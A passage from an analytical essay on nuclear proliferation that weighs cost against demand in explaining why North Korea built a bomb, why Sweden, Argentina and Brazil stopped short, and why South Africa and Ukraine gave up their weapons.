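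Part of that delay came from the Agreed Framework, which kept the reactor idle for eight years, rather than from management. Subtracting those years cuts Hymans's figure from 29 years to 21, not far from the average of about 17 for the three projects that succeeded after 1970. The comparison is rough, since other work went on during the freeze.

Hymans has more trouble explaining North Korea's later progress. The country went from its first test to a probable thermonuclear device in 11 years. The United States took seven and France eight, and both had far more money and far better institutions. North Korea knew that such a weapon was possible, which made the job easier, but a programme crippled by fear and favouritism should still have taken longer.

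Kim Jong Un, who succeeded his father in 2011, may have managed the scientists unusually well. He gave them new apartments and public honours, and he kept the missile programme going through a run of failed launches in 2016. Good management would fit Hymans's view of what makes a programme work, but finding it in North Korea would contradict his expectation of where it will appear. Outsiders know too little about conditions inside the laboratories to tell whether this explanation is right.

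Debs and Monteiro argue that poor management can lengthen a programme but cannot explain why a state gives up or why an enemy attacks. The North Korean case supports this argument, because the programme's slowness gave the country's enemies two decades to destroy it and they never did.

### Why did nobody attack?

North Korea is one of the weak states without firm security guarantees that Monteiro and Debs expect to want a bomb. It has half of South Korea's population and, in the Atlantic Council's words, "a tiny fraction of the wealth". To finish the bomb, it had to ensure that attacking it would bring its enemies more harm than they would accept, and it could do this in two ways.

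Seoul lies about 50 kilometres from the border, within range of North Korean artillery and rockets. In 1994 American planners thought they could destroy the Yongbyon reactor fairly easily, but they estimated that a war would cause hundreds of thousands of military casualties within three months. China had promised in a 1961 treaty to defend North Korea, and Chinese troops had fought the United States in Korea a decade before that. Any American president had to consider that China might intervene again.

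The 1994 crisis is only moderate evidence that these dangers deterred an attack, because the Clinton administration knew about them and kept preparing to strike until Carter obtained the freeze. The events of 2003 are stronger evidence, because the United States invaded Iraq partly over a nuclear programme that no longer existed but did not attack North Korea, which was openly separating plutonium. Iraq had no great-power protector and could not threaten an allied capital on the same scale. But the United States also had other reasons not to attack North Korea. The Iraq war tied down much of the American army, and once North Korea had moved its plutonium, the United States no longer knew where to find it.

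Debs and Monteiro can explain why Chinese protection made an attack on North Korea dangerous, but they also need to explain why China did not use its own leverage. By the 2000s China was North Korea's main trading partner and could have used the threat of abandonment that worked on Taiwan. It supported United Nations sanctions after the 2006 test but never cut off the trade that kept the regime alive, apparently because it feared the regime's collapse more than its nuclear weapons. Xi Jinping's visit to Pyongyang in June 2026 suggests that this has not changed.

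If North Korea could already deter an attack with its artillery, its need for a bomb is less obvious. The best explanation is that it could use artillery to punish an invasion but not to stop the United States from removing the regime, and that the gap between the two Koreas' armies was widening every year.

### What did North Korea want the weapons for?

The usual explanation is that North Korea's leaders wanted nuclear weapons to survive. The country lost cheap imports and its allies' political support when the Soviet Union collapsed and Russia and China established relations with South Korea. After the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, its leaders had reason to fear that the United States would attack them next.

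These events better explain why North Korea continued its program than why it started. It began building the plutonium reactor around 1980, when it still had alliance treaties with the Soviet Union and China. The loss of Soviet backing therefore came too late to be the original cause, although North Korea may already have doubted its allies, and the United States kept nuclear weapons in South Korea until 1991.

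Insecurity also led North Korea to opposite decisions. Farago argues that it led Kim Jong Il to trade the programme for aid in 1994. A decade later the regime was still isolated and afraid, and it built the bomb. A demand theory has to explain when fear leads a government to bargain and when it leads the government to arm. This plausibly depends on whether the government believes the other side will keep its promises, and by 2003 neither side had much reason to trust the other.

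Some American officials have thought that North Korea wanted nuclear weapons for a more aggressive purpose. One quoted in a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2017) said it wanted them to reunify the peninsula on its own terms. Its missiles would suit either purpose, because they could deter the United States both from attacking North Korea and from defending South Korea. But a regime that wanted the bomb mainly for conquest would have had less reason to accept an eight-year freeze on its only source of plutonium when it was close to having a bomb.

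North Korea's demand for nuclear weapons has hardened since it built them. Trump met Kim Jong Un three times in 2018 and 2019, and after the first meeting North Korea committed to working towards denuclearization. In November 2026 Trump returned from Asia without a fourth meeting. *Why the fourth Trump and Kim Jong Un summit keeps not happening* (Cole, 2026) cites Edward Howell, a specialist on North Korea, as saying that Kim Jong Un would talk only if the United States accepted North Korea as a nuclear state. *트럼프, 김정은에 만나자 요청했지만⋯北 조건 내걸어 무산* (Kim, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that American officials had considered a statement that would neither recognize the arsenal nor demand its removal, in return for limits on nuclear and missile tests. North Korea reportedly set conditions the officials could not accept, and the White House says its policy has not changed.

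### What one success can refute

North Korea shows that a poor, isolated dictatorship can build a bomb, and that a state can leave the NPT, endure decades of sanctions and keep its weapons. But one success is much weaker evidence of how likely the next one is. Hymans had already counted North Korea as one of three successes among his ten cases, so its bomb does not change the poor record of programmes that began after 1970.

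Iraq and Libya both had more money than North Korea, but neither had a neighboring great power determined to keep its regime in place, and neither could threaten an enemy's capital with comparable destruction. Libya also never made the bomb a steady priority. These differences suggest why North Korea succeeded and they did not. The case therefore fits Debs and Monteiro's explanation better than Horowitz's emphasis on cost, but Debs and Monteiro developed their theory partly with this case in mind, so it is not an independent test.

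Any explanation still has to include demand for the weapons. Dozens of countries could have spent $40 million a year on a weapons programme, or even ten times that, but most never chose to.

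## Why did Sweden, Argentina and Brazil stop before building a bomb?

Sweden, Argentina and Brazil all got far enough towards a nuclear weapon to have a fair idea of what finishing one would take. Each had reactors, trained scientists and officers who wanted to keep the option open. None built a bomb, although no foreign government bombed their plants. Cost may have stopped them, or it may have been just one more reason not to build a bomb they had little need for.

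Historians can look for different evidence of whether cost or lack of need stopped a country. If cost was decisive, budget papers should show ministers refusing the bomb because of its price or asking for a cheaper version, and their interest should return when more money is available. If the country lacked a need for the bomb, cabinet records should show ministers turning it down before they discussed the price, and the country should go without one even in years when it could easily afford it.

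### Sweden's twenty years of preparation

The fullest evidence comes from Sweden. *Sweden and the Bomb* (Jonter 2001) draws on declassified files from FOA, the country's defence research institute. Eleven days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the supreme commander's representative asked FOA what it knew about the new weapon. The institute worked mainly on protecting Sweden from nuclear attack, but from the start it also studied how Sweden might build a bomb.

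In December 1945 Gustaf Ljunggren, who headed one of FOA's departments, proposed reversing the American order, in which weapons came first and civilian nuclear energy followed. Sweden would develop nuclear energy and get plutonium for weapons as a by-product. The plan was meant to save money and scarce scientists, and it let politicians put off the decision on whether to build a bomb. It also made the military option depend on what the civilian industry chose to build.

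Over the next twenty years Swedish officials costed the bomb repeatedly.

| Year of estimate | Size of the plan | Cost in million kronor | Expected timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 5–10 weapons a year | 450 | At least 8 years |
| 1953 | 3–5 weapons a year | 378, plus 41 a year | Reactors ready in 1960 and 1963 |
| 1955 | 5 weapons a year | 350, plus 45 a year | 8–10 years |
| 1962 | 100 weapons | 1,115–1,988 | First weapon in 1972 |
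| 1965 | 100 weapons | 1,950 | 5.5 years after a decision |

The last two figures are much higher partly because they include the aircraft, missiles or submarines that would carry the weapons.

Sweden's case for a bomb was mainly military. As Bergenäs explains in an article for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, the country could not match the Soviet Union's conventional forces, so small nuclear weapons looked attractive as a defence against invasion. The head of the air force publicly called for them in 1952, and the supreme commander did so in 1954. Prime Minister Tage Erlander was also in favour, but the issue split his Social Democratic Party and his government.

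In 1958 FOA drew up two research programmes. One would prepare a weapon design and cost about 120 million kronor between 1959 and 1965. The other would cover only protection and cost about 100 million. That July parliament chose protection. The 20 million kronor difference can hardly explain the choice, although members knew that approving the first programme would lead to much larger costs. The government argued that the technology was not ready for a final decision and that Sweden could keep its "freedom of action" in the meantime.

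FOA did not always respect the limit. In 1960, for example, it obtained a detailed study of how, where and at what cost Sweden could produce plutonium, although its instructions for 1960–61 ruled out research aimed at such information. An official inquiry in 1987 cleared the institute of breaking the rules, but Jonter, working from the files, concludes that it broke them a few times. From 1962 the government no longer issued the ban. Jonter thinks ministers did this quietly because parliament would probably have refused an open request to widen the research.

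By 1965 Sweden had the scientists, a good understanding of weapon design and a reactor industry, but no plant to separate plutonium. Its reactors needed uranium and heavy water, and it did not have enough of either that was free of foreign inspection. FOA, Sweden's defence research institute, had handled less than a kilogram of plutonium in total.

Estimates of how close this put Sweden to a bomb vary widely. The journalist Christer Larsson wrote in the 1980s that Sweden had been six months away in 1965. Jonter rejects that and suggests about two years. The military's estimate at the time was five and a half years, which looks more realistic, because a working party had calculated in 1961 that the separation plant alone would take four years. Jonter also denies that Sweden had a weapons programme in the strict sense, since no government ever decided to build a weapon. Jo and Gartzke, however,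 count Sweden as having had one.

### Could Sweden afford both a bomb and an air force?

The group that produced the 1962 estimate also calculated that a hundred weapons would take 5 percent of the defence budget if Sweden built them between 1965 and 1975, or 2.7 percent if it spread the work over fifteen years. The most expensive option would cost about 200 million kronor a year, or nearly $40 million at the exchange rate of the time. The group concluded that Sweden could pay for this without significant cuts to other weapons.

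The group that estimated the cost thought Sweden should have nuclear weapons unless an international ban came first, so it had a reason to keep the estimate low. Large weapons projects also tend to cost more than planned. But even twice the estimate would have been only a tenth of the defence budget.

Spending a tenth of the budget on nuclear weapons would have left the Swedish armed forces with less for aircraft, tanks and ships, at a time when the country was also developing a new combat aircraft, the Viggen. OSW, a Polish government-funded research centre, counts this among several economic, political, military and social reasons the programme ended, arguing that a neutral state could not afford both nuclear weapons and large conventional forces. This argument has some support from 1965, when the army administration left nuclear weapons out of its requests for the supreme commander's new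 defence plan and asked only to keep the option open. Jonter does not report why, so a preference for conventional weapons is only a plausible explanation.

Cost is a weaker explanation for what the government did next. The defence staff wanted about 50 million kronor for design work and stocks of raw materials, which would have shortened the wait after any decision to build. FOA made a first request for 6 million. In the 1966 budget the government granted half of this but assigned it to other defence research. Jonter dates the practical end of the Swedish bomb programme to that decision. The whole request was about 3 percent of what the weapons plan would have cost in a single year. A government that wanted a bomb but found it too expensive would probably have paid that much to keep the option open.

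Ministers may have feared that small preparations would commit them to spending the full two billion kronor. Cabinet minutes might show whether they did. Jonter's 2001 study concentrates on FOA's research, and he says the government's reasoning remains unclear.

### American fuel, American protection and Swedish voters

Price did matter for fuel, because the United States was selling enriched uranium so cheaply that Sweden's civilian industry had little reason to use costlier Swedish uranium. American fuel came with American inspection, so a reactor that ran on it could not supply a weapons programme, which undid Ljunggren's plan.

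The United States may have intended that. In 1960 its National Security Council decided to try to stop Sweden from developing the ability to build nuclear weapons. In January 1963 the FOA chemist Jan Rydberg asked Glenn Seaborg, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, whether the low prices had a political purpose. Seaborg denied it, then asked whether Sweden was planning a bomb.

Losing the civilian route added more to the bomb's political difficulty than to its estimated cost. The 1965 estimate assumed a reactor built only for weapons, yet it was slightly below the highest estimate from 1962. Work on a civilian reactor could serve both purposes without anyone having to choose between them, but a purely military reactor would have needed open approval from a parliament that was likely to refuse.

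According to OSW, the United States also secretly gave Sweden security assurances in the 1960s, including nuclear guarantees. If Swedish leaders believed them, they had less need of a bomb than the country's neutrality suggests, and Sweden is a weaker counterexample to the theory that protected states abstain. But only a small circle could have known about the secret assurances, so they cannot explain the opposition among voters and party members.

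Lind (2026), in *Sweden's Slippery Slope*, credits that opposition, especially the Social Democratic women, with stopping the bomb. Lind directs the Swedish branch of a doctors' movement against nuclear weapons and was addressing fellow campaigners, so the account may exaggerate. The timing supports part of the claim, because the party had split by 1958, before cheap American fuel disrupted the plans. Opposition explains the postponement well, but it is a weaker explanation for why the armed forces had stopped asking for the weapons by 1965.

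Jonter (2010), in *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968*, attributes Sweden's decision to a combination of growing public opposition, conflict between civilian and military aims, American discouragement and stronger international norms. He does not single out cost. Most likely, party politics delayed the decision in 1958, and by the time the delay ended the bomb programme had lost its civilian cover and many of its supporters. Competition for defence money made the bomb easier to give up, but there is no sign in the surviving figures that Sweden was unable to pay for it.

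Parliament declared in 1968 that nuclear weapons were not in Sweden's interest, and the government signed the NPT that August. Sweden then grew much richer and stayed outside any formal alliance until it joined NATO in 2024, but did not resume its bomb programme. This is consistent with money not having been the main obstacle, though the treaty also bound Sweden. Some Swedes have reopened the question, including Wennstrom, a researcher at the Swedish Defence University who has called for reviving the old programme. The chief of defence, General Michael Claesson, said in October 2025 that there was no plan to do so (Allen 2025, *Sweden's Top General Sets Record Straight on Rumors Over Nuclear Weapons Program*).

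### How far did Argentina and Brazil get?

Argentina and Brazil did their most sensitive nuclear work under military governments, and neither belonged to the NPT, which both considered discriminatory. In November 1983, three weeks before the elected president Raúl Alfonsín took office, Argentina's generals revealed an enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in Patagonia, outside international safeguards. Freire Junior, Hurtado and colleagues (2015), in *Nuclear Weapons in Regional Contexts*, report that in its first year the plant made a few tons of uranium, too slightly enriched for a weapon. Argentina had also separated plutonium in a laboratory and was building a reprocessing plant.

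In 1975 Brazil agreed to buy eight power reactors from West Germany, along with enrichment and reprocessing technology, for $10 billion. Goldemberg, Feu Alvim and Mafra (2018), in *The Denuclearization of Brazil and Argentina*, call the plan grandiose. The government presented it as a response to the oil crisis, but reactors would have saved little oil because Brazil got most of its electricity from hydropower. President Ernesto Geisel told his National Security Council that Brazil had no intention of building nuclear weapons but should leave the option open.

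The German deal brought Brazil little closer to that option. All the equipment came under unusually strict inspection. The United States had vetoed the sale of centrifuges, so West Germany offered an untested enrichment process, which Brazil later abandoned. Kroenig counts Brazil among the recipients of sensitive assistance, but the enrichment method that eventually worked came from Brazil's navy.

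Brazil's armed forces had started secret nuclear programmes of their own around 1979, with little coordination between the three services. The air force experimented with lasers, and the army planned a reactor that could have made plutonium. The navy built centrifuges, officially to fuel a submarine, and by the end of the 1980s it had enriched uranium to 20 percent, well below weapons grade. A government review in 1990 found that almost everything except the navy's work had lapsed.

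Scholars disagree about whether Argentina and Brazil had weapons programmes. Goldemberg and colleagues find no evidence that either country was effectively engaged in making weapons, while Dunlap, in a University of Chicago dissertation, describes early-stage weapons development in both. A secret Brazilian document of November 1984, approved by the president, listed nuclear explosives among the aims of the military work. The general who signed it later said the explosives were for engineering jobs such as digging a channel.

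Much of this disagreement is over what counts as a bomb. A nuclear explosive for digging channels is hard to tell apart from a weapon, and India had also called its 1974 test peaceful. Goldemberg served in the Brazilian government that shut down the secret work, so he knew it unusually well but also had a stake in how it is remembered. Even on Dunlap's reading, Argentina and Brazil were both years from a bomb, because neither had produced a stock of weapons-grade material.

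### A rivalry with little danger in it

Argentina and Brazil competed for influence in South America, and each watched the other's nuclear progress. In 1981 Brazil's National Security Council staff warned that Argentina could build a nuclear device sooner than Brazil could. But the next year, Brazilian intelligence agents in Buenos Aires concluded that Argentina was not building one.

Debs and Monteiro quote Admiral Maximiano da Fonseca, Brazil's navy minister from 1979 to 1984, as saying, "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats." His reason fits the other evidence, and he ran the service with the most successful enrichment project, although a minister with a secret programme might well deny wanting a bomb. The navy apparently wanted the technology more for its submarine, and for the independence and prestige that came with it, than for a weapon.

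Argentina had a better reason to feel threatened, since it lost a war over the Falkland Islands in 1982 to Britain, a nuclear power. But the defeat also discredited the generals, the people most likely to respond by building a bomb, and they gave up power the following year.

Argentina and Brazil began to reconcile before the return of civilian rule, which is often given as the reason they stopped. Argentina's military government supported Brazil when the United States opposed Brazil's nuclear deal with West Germany, because both countries resented foreign control of nuclear technology. In 1979 the two countries and Paraguay settled a dispute over dams on the Paraná river. Dunlap finds that serious efforts at nuclear cooperation began nearly a decade before elected government returned. But enrichment and reprocessing work continued throughout those talks, so better relations alone did not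 end the secret programmes.

Argentina and Brazil opened their enrichment plants to each other under elected presidents. In December 1983 the two countries' physics societies had asked their governments to let each country check the other. Argentina's president, Raúl Alfonsín, and Brazil's new president, José Sarney, issued a joint declaration on nuclear policy in November 1985 and then visited each other's enrichment plants. Brazil's 1988 constitution allows only peaceful nuclear activity, though at first this left room for "peaceful" explosions. In 1990 President Fernando Collor de Mello publicly closed a shaft in the Amazon region that the military had supposedly dug for a nuclear test. That November he and Carlos Menem, Alfonsín's successor, announced a common nuclear policy.

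In 1991 Argentina and Brazil signed a treaty that gave up nuclear explosions of every kind and created ABACC, the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials, through which each country helps inspect the other. Another agreement that December added IAEA safeguards, which gave outsiders the assurance that the NPT would have provided. ABACC was easier to accept than the NPT because it gave both countries the same duties and let them keep their enrichment plants and plans for nuclear submarines. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

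### Did debt stop them?

Argentina and Brazil both fell into a severe debt crisis in the 1980s. Goldemberg and colleagues write that Brazil's nuclear work was already short of money after the German deal. Suspicion of Brazil's nuclear aims also led the United States to block exports of fast computers to the country, including some for the state oil company and the space institute. Collor and Menem were both opening their economies, so Solingen's argument about governments that need foreign trade and loans fits the final agreements fairly well, though not the reconciliation of the 1970s.

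Brazil's spending suggests that debt was not decisive. In 1975, when it could still borrow freely, it committed $10 billion to power stations under strict inspection. When money ran short in the 1980s, the navy kept enriching uranium, the work most useful for a bomb. Brazil later recovered from the debt crisis and still did not build one. Goldemberg and colleagues note that Brazil is the only one of the world's ten largest economies that has mastered producing nuclear fuel but neither owns nuclear weapons nor relies on another country's. Its treaties and constitution now prohibit nuclear weapons, but it accepted those limits voluntarily.

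The evidence on Argentina is thinner. Its finances were poor for most of these years, so either a shortage of money or a lack of need could explain why it stopped. The armed forces' budget requests from the early 1980s would help separate the two explanations, especially if they showed the finance ministry refusing money for explosives while paying for reactors. Goldemberg and colleagues give no estimate of what finishing a bomb would have cost Argentina or Brazil. If neither government had made such an estimate, cost could hardly have been the reason they stopped.

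They also point to trade, which is six times greater between Brazil and Argentina than between India and Pakistan. Trade may well help keep the peace now. But much of it grew after Brazil and Argentina had settled their quarrels, so it explains why their agreement has lasted better than why they reached it.

### Why capable states may find it easier to stop

A government that can build a bomb quickly gives up less by stopping, because it can start again if the world becomes more dangerous. Mattiacci and Jones (2016), in *(Nuclear) Change of Plans*, tested this idea with a multistate model, which estimates how likely countries are to move from one stage of a nuclear programme to another, including backwards. They found that countries with this ability, known as nuclear latency, are more likely to pursue and acquire weapons, but also more likely to abandon a programme.

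Brazil fits this well, because it renounced weapons but kept the navy's centrifuges. Sweden fits only in part. Its "freedom of action" policy rested on much the same reasoning, but when Sweden stopped, it also dropped its plans for a reprocessing plant, and by 1972 it had closed FOA's plutonium laboratories.

If the ability to build a bomb can push states either toward or away from building one, counting how many capable states built bombs will understate how much capacity matters. Some capable countries without weapons may have stopped partly because they were capable.

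Mattiacci and Jones also found that the nonproliferation regime, meaning the NPT and the controls around it, discourages states from starting programmes but makes states that already have one less likely to give it up. This may be because the regime deters half-hearted governments, so those that start anyway are unusually determined. Sweden, Argentina and Brazil do not contradict this finding, since all three had given up their plans before the treaty bound them.

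## Why did South Africa and Ukraine give up nuclear weapons?

South Africa and Ukraine gave up existing warheads, unlike Sweden, Argentina and Brazil, which gave up the option of building them. South Africa is the only state that has built nuclear weapons and then dismantled all of them. Ukraine never had a weapons programme of its own, but thousands of Soviet warheads were on its territory when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Within five years, it had transferred them all to Russia.

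The two cases test different explanations. South Africa could make bombs as well in 1989 as in 1985, so a lack of capacity cannot explain why it stopped. Its government's aims must have changed. Ukraine had a growing reason to want a deterrent, because Russian politicians were disputing its borders, but it lacked much of what it needed to use and replace the weapons. If capacity matters as much as Horowitz thinks, it should help explain why Ukraine gave them up.

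### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa mined its own uranium, enriched it at home and had a modern industrial economy, as The National Interest's *Why South Africa Built Nuclear Weapons and Gave Up Nuclear Weapons* points out. Its pilot enrichment plant produced its first highly enriched uranium in 1978, and by 1989 the country had six bombs and part of a seventh. They were the same simple type as the Hiroshima bomb, with an estimated yield of 10,000 to 18,000 tons of TNT each, according to the American nonprofit NTI.

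South Africa's programme was small and, at its peak, could make only one or two bombs a year. Armscor, the state arms company that ran it, had about 100 people on the project in the early 1980s and about 300 by 1989, about half of whom worked directly on the weapons. Even if the programme cost much more than the official figure of under a billion rand, cost is a poor explanation for giving up the bombs. The government had already spent most of the money, and six finished bombs are fairly cheap to keep.

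A 1983 American intelligence report, cited in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa’s Nuclear Weapons Program*, dates the start of South Africa's weapons programme to 1973. NTI's *South Africa Nuclear Overview* reports that President F. W. de Klerk and the IAEA's inspectors both dated it to 1974. Large Cuban forces did not arrive in Angola until late 1975, so the Angolan war cannot have started the programme.

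The war in Angola helps explain why South Africa continued its nuclear programme. Its army fought there against a government that had Soviet arms and, by 1988, about 50,000 Cuban soldiers. South Africa adopted a deterrence strategy in 1978 because, according to NTI, it feared that Soviet-backed forces would invade it or Namibia, which it controlled. The Nuclear Museum, an American history website, describes a plan in three phases. South Africa would first deny having a nuclear programme. If the danger grew, it would secretly tell Western governments about the bombs, hoping that they would step in. As a last resort, it would reveal the weapons publicly or test one. The bombs were mainly a way to get American attention, and would have been of little use against guerrillas or scattered Cuban units.

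### Why de Klerk dismantled them

De Klerk became president in September 1989. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, Waldo Stumpf, who chaired the committee that oversaw the dismantling of South Africa's nuclear weapons, recalled that de Klerk approved it in principle that November. The formal order followed on 26 February 1990. South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991, but the government kept the weapons program and its dismantling secret until de Klerk told parliament on 24 March 1993. IAEA inspectors confirmed the dismantling that summer.

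By the time de Klerk decided to give up the weapons, the threat had faded. In December 1988 South Africa, Angola and Cuba had agreed that Cuban troops would leave Angola and that Namibia would become independent. Soviet influence in Africa was already shrinking in 1989, and this probably contributed to the decision. NTI lists the dissolution of the Soviet Union itself among the reasons, but that came two years later.

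A fading threat is not enough to make a country destroy its bombs, since Britain and France kept theirs after the Cold War. South Africa had an extra reason. It was cut off from much of the world economy, and its government concluded that it would gain more by giving the weapons up. This fits Solingen's argument about governments that need foreign trade and loans. However, the bomb was only a small part of South Africa's isolation. Most sanctions were a response to apartheid, the system of white rule. President George H. W. Bush lifted the main American sanctions on 10 July 1991, the day South Africa joined the NPT, but the law had made lifting them conditional on political reforms such as freeing prisoners.

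De Klerk may also have wanted to keep the bombs from the next government. On 2 February 1990 he legalized the African National Congress, the main black liberation movement, and nine days later he freed its leader, Nelson Mandela. The order to destroy the bombs came 15 days after that. Officials also shredded the programme's technical records before the public announcement. The timing fits this motive, but de Klerk had approved the dismantling in principle before these reforms, and the government kept the highly enriched uranium, by far the hardest part to replace. The African National Congress inherited the uranium in 1994. The material was under international inspection by then, so any attempt to make weapons from it would probably have been detected.

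The end of the Angolan war probably mattered most, since it is hard to imagine the generals giving up their weapons of last resort while 50,000 Cuban troops were across the border. Fear of a successor government explains the hurry and the shredding of documents better than it explains the decision to disarm.

### What did Ukraine inherit?

Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its territory at the end of 1991. The counts below come from *Non-Proliferation and State Succession* (Budjeryn 2022), a history based on Ukrainian, Kazakh and American archives. The notes on use draw mainly on *Interpreting the Bomb* (Sinovets and Budjeryn 2017).

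| Weapons | Warheads | Usefulness to Ukraine against Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 46 SS-24 missiles | 460 | Built in Ukraine, but with too long a minimum range to hit European Russia |
| 130 SS-19 missiles | 780 | Suitable range, but toxic fuel and a service life ending in 1998 |
| 44 long-range bombers | About 600, on cruise missiles | Weakest safeguards against unauthorized use |
| Tactical (short-range) weapons | About 2,600 | All in Russia by May 1992 |

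Ukraine had nuclear warheads on its territory but lacked operational control, the ability to launch them, because only the Russian president held the briefcase and codes that could authorize a launch. Ukraine's first president, Leonid Kravchuk, shared a spoken code with General Volodymyr Mikhtyuk, who commanded the missile army there, and Mikhtyuk was not supposed to obey an order from Moscow without it. This gave Kravchuk a veto, but it depended entirely on Mikhtyuk's loyalty. Kravchuk also wanted a technical "blocking button", but in April 1992 a Ukrainian missile engineer told him that nobody could add one without Russia's consent.

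Ukraine had physical custody of the warheads. Ukrainian troops guarded the central storage sites, so Russia could not take the strategic warheads back without Ukraine's agreement. Budjeryn at first wrote that Moscow still ran these sites. Steven Pifer, an American diplomat who had worked on the negotiations, disputed this in *The Disintegration of the USSR and the Fate of the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025), and Budjeryn accepted the correction.

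### Could Ukraine have kept an arsenal?

Analysts in the 1990s estimated that Ukraine would need six to 18 months to gain control over launches. Its factories had built the SS-24 and made guidance systems and locking devices for other Soviet missiles. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command systems, thought the initial cost of assembling a force from these parts would be fairly small.

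Keeping such a force for decades would have been much harder. Ukraine had uranium mines and 15 power reactors, but no plant for enrichment, reprocessing or making warheads, and the warheads it had inherited would wear out in five to ten years. In mid-1993 its space agency studied what it would take to build a centrifuge plant, a warhead factory and a guidance system for the SS-24 missile. A former head of the agency remembered the estimate as $3 billion. The Foreign Ministry separately calculated that reprocessing material from expired warheads would cost $400–500 million a year.

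Responsible Statecraft (2023), an online magazine, calls the cost of an indigenous programme prohibitive, though the $3 billion figure alone does not show that. It is only about twice South Korea's higher estimate of what North Korea has spent on its bomb, and Sinovets and Budjeryn think Ukraine started with far more technical capacity than India, Pakistan or North Korea had. But Ukraine would have had to find the money during hyperinflation and a collapse in output. It also depended on Russia for the reactor fuel that supplied about 30 percent of its energy, and it expected sanctions if it kept the weapons.

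Ukraine may have been shorter of time than of money, because Russia would have had months to attack before Ukraine could fire anything back. When Ukraine briefly stopped sending tactical weapons to Russia in 1992, Russian officials threatened to destroy the remaining ones where they stood. Debs and Monteiro expect a weak state with no great-power protector to give up its nuclear ambitions or suffer an attack, and Ukraine fits that prediction well. The case supports Horowitz less clearly, since Ukraine could have built the missing plants if its neighbours had left it alone and its creditors had kept lending.

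### What Ukraine wanted for the weapons

Ukraine's parliament declared in July 1990, before independence, that the country intended to become free of nuclear weapons. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster had turned many Ukrainians against anything nuclear. Independence leaders also saw that keeping Soviet missiles would tie Ukraine to Moscow, which controlled and serviced the missiles. In their view the arsenal threatened Ukraine's sovereignty, a possibility that theories of nuclear demand usually ignore.

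After independence, disputes with Russia over Crimea and the Soviet fleet based there made Ukraine's leaders more cautious about disarming. In April 1992 parliament demanded security guarantees in return for disarmament. By December the Foreign Ministry was claiming "ownership" of the warheads' components, which would entitle Ukraine to compensation. Yuri Kostenko, a minister who led parliament's sceptics, wanted to keep the SS-24 missiles for the time being. Budjeryn finds that almost nobody argued for a permanent deterrent. The main exception was General Volodymyr Tolubko, who wanted to run a deterrent jointly with Russia and seemed more worried about the United States than about Russia.

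Sinovets and Budjeryn conclude that Ukrainian politicians were not used to thinking in terms of deterrence, but this explanation may be too simple. Sinovets, citing a 2016 interview with Kravchuk, reports that he was apparently interested in exploring a Ukrainian deterrent. A year later, Kravchuk told Budjeryn that nobody had seriously considered taking control of the weapons. Many of the official records are still secret. The government's actions at the time look more like bargaining than preparation to keep the weapons, because it commissioned studies but never told the general staff to plan for taking control.

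Kazakhstan also inherited more than 1,000 missile warheads from the Soviet Union, and its president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, briefly called it a "temporary" nuclear state. In May 1992 he signed a defence treaty with Russia and other former Soviet republics, and within days he promised to disarm. He was also hoping for American investment, including a large oil deal with Chevron. Ukraine feared Russia and held out for two more years, so its insecurity seems to have affected the terms it demanded more than the final outcome.

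American officials unintentionally encouraged this bargaining. They came to Kyiv asking above all about warheads, which Budjeryn argues convinced Ukrainian politicians that the warheads were valuable. In January 1994 the American, Russian and Ukrainian presidents agreed that Ukraine would send the strategic warheads to Russia, and Russia would supply reactor fuel to match the value of the uranium in them. The United States underwrote the fuel, as Harvard's Belfer Center notes, and paid to dismantle the missiles, silos and bombers. Ukraine's parliament voted to join the NPT that November, and the last warheads left in mid-1996.

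### What the Budapest Memorandum promised

On 5 December 1994 the leaders of Ukraine, Russia, Britain and the United States signed the *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine’s accession to the Treaty* (1994), usually known as the Budapest Memorandum. Russia, Britain and the United States made these commitments:

1. They would respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders.
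2. They would not threaten or use force against its territory or political independence, and would never use their weapons against it except in self-defence or otherwise in line with the UN Charter.
3. They would not use economic coercion to make Ukraine serve their own interests.
4. They would seek immediate help for Ukraine from the UN Security Council if it became the victim of aggression, or of a threat of aggression, "in which nuclear weapons are used".
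5. They would not use nuclear weapons against Ukraine unless it attacked them, their territories, their forces or their allies in association with a nuclear-armed state.
6. They would consult with Ukraine if a question arose about these commitments.

The Budapest Memorandum did not commit anyone to defend Ukraine. Its fourth point calls for Security Council action only in response to aggression with nuclear weapons, and Russia can veto any such action. Most of the text repeated commitments the United States, Britain and Russia had already made in the UN Charter, in a 1975 European security agreement and in statements to NPT members. The English version uses the word "assurances", which American officials distinguished from the guarantees they gave to formal allies, but the Ukrainian and Russian versions use a word that means "guarantees". France and China gave assurances in separate documents,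 according to Polskie Radio (2025).

Ukraine's leaders knew the promises were weak. They had asked the United States for more, and by the end of 1992 they could see they would not get it. When parliament approved the NPT, it added that Ukraine would treat force or economic coercion by a nuclear state as grounds for leaving the treaty.

### The argument after 2014 and 2022

Russia broke the first two commitments when it seized Crimea in 2014. Ukraine called for consultations under the sixth point that March, but the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, did not come to the meeting even though he was in Paris, Budjeryn told Connecticut Public (2022). Russia invaded the rest of Ukraine in February 2022.

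The University of Chicago political scientist John Mearsheimer (1993) had warned of such a war during the talks, in *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent*. He judged Russia to be about three times as powerful as Ukraine, so he expected Ukraine's conventional forces to lose eventually. He also thought that no Western state would give Ukraine a meaningful guarantee, which left nuclear weapons as the only reliable deterrent. Russia might consider attacking before the weapons were ready, but he expected even a small chance of nuclear retaliation to dissuade it. Sinovets and Budjeryn report that an NGO gave Ukrainian members of parliament a translation of the article with a rebuttal, and that the next day they asked for 70 more copies of the article but none of the rebuttal.

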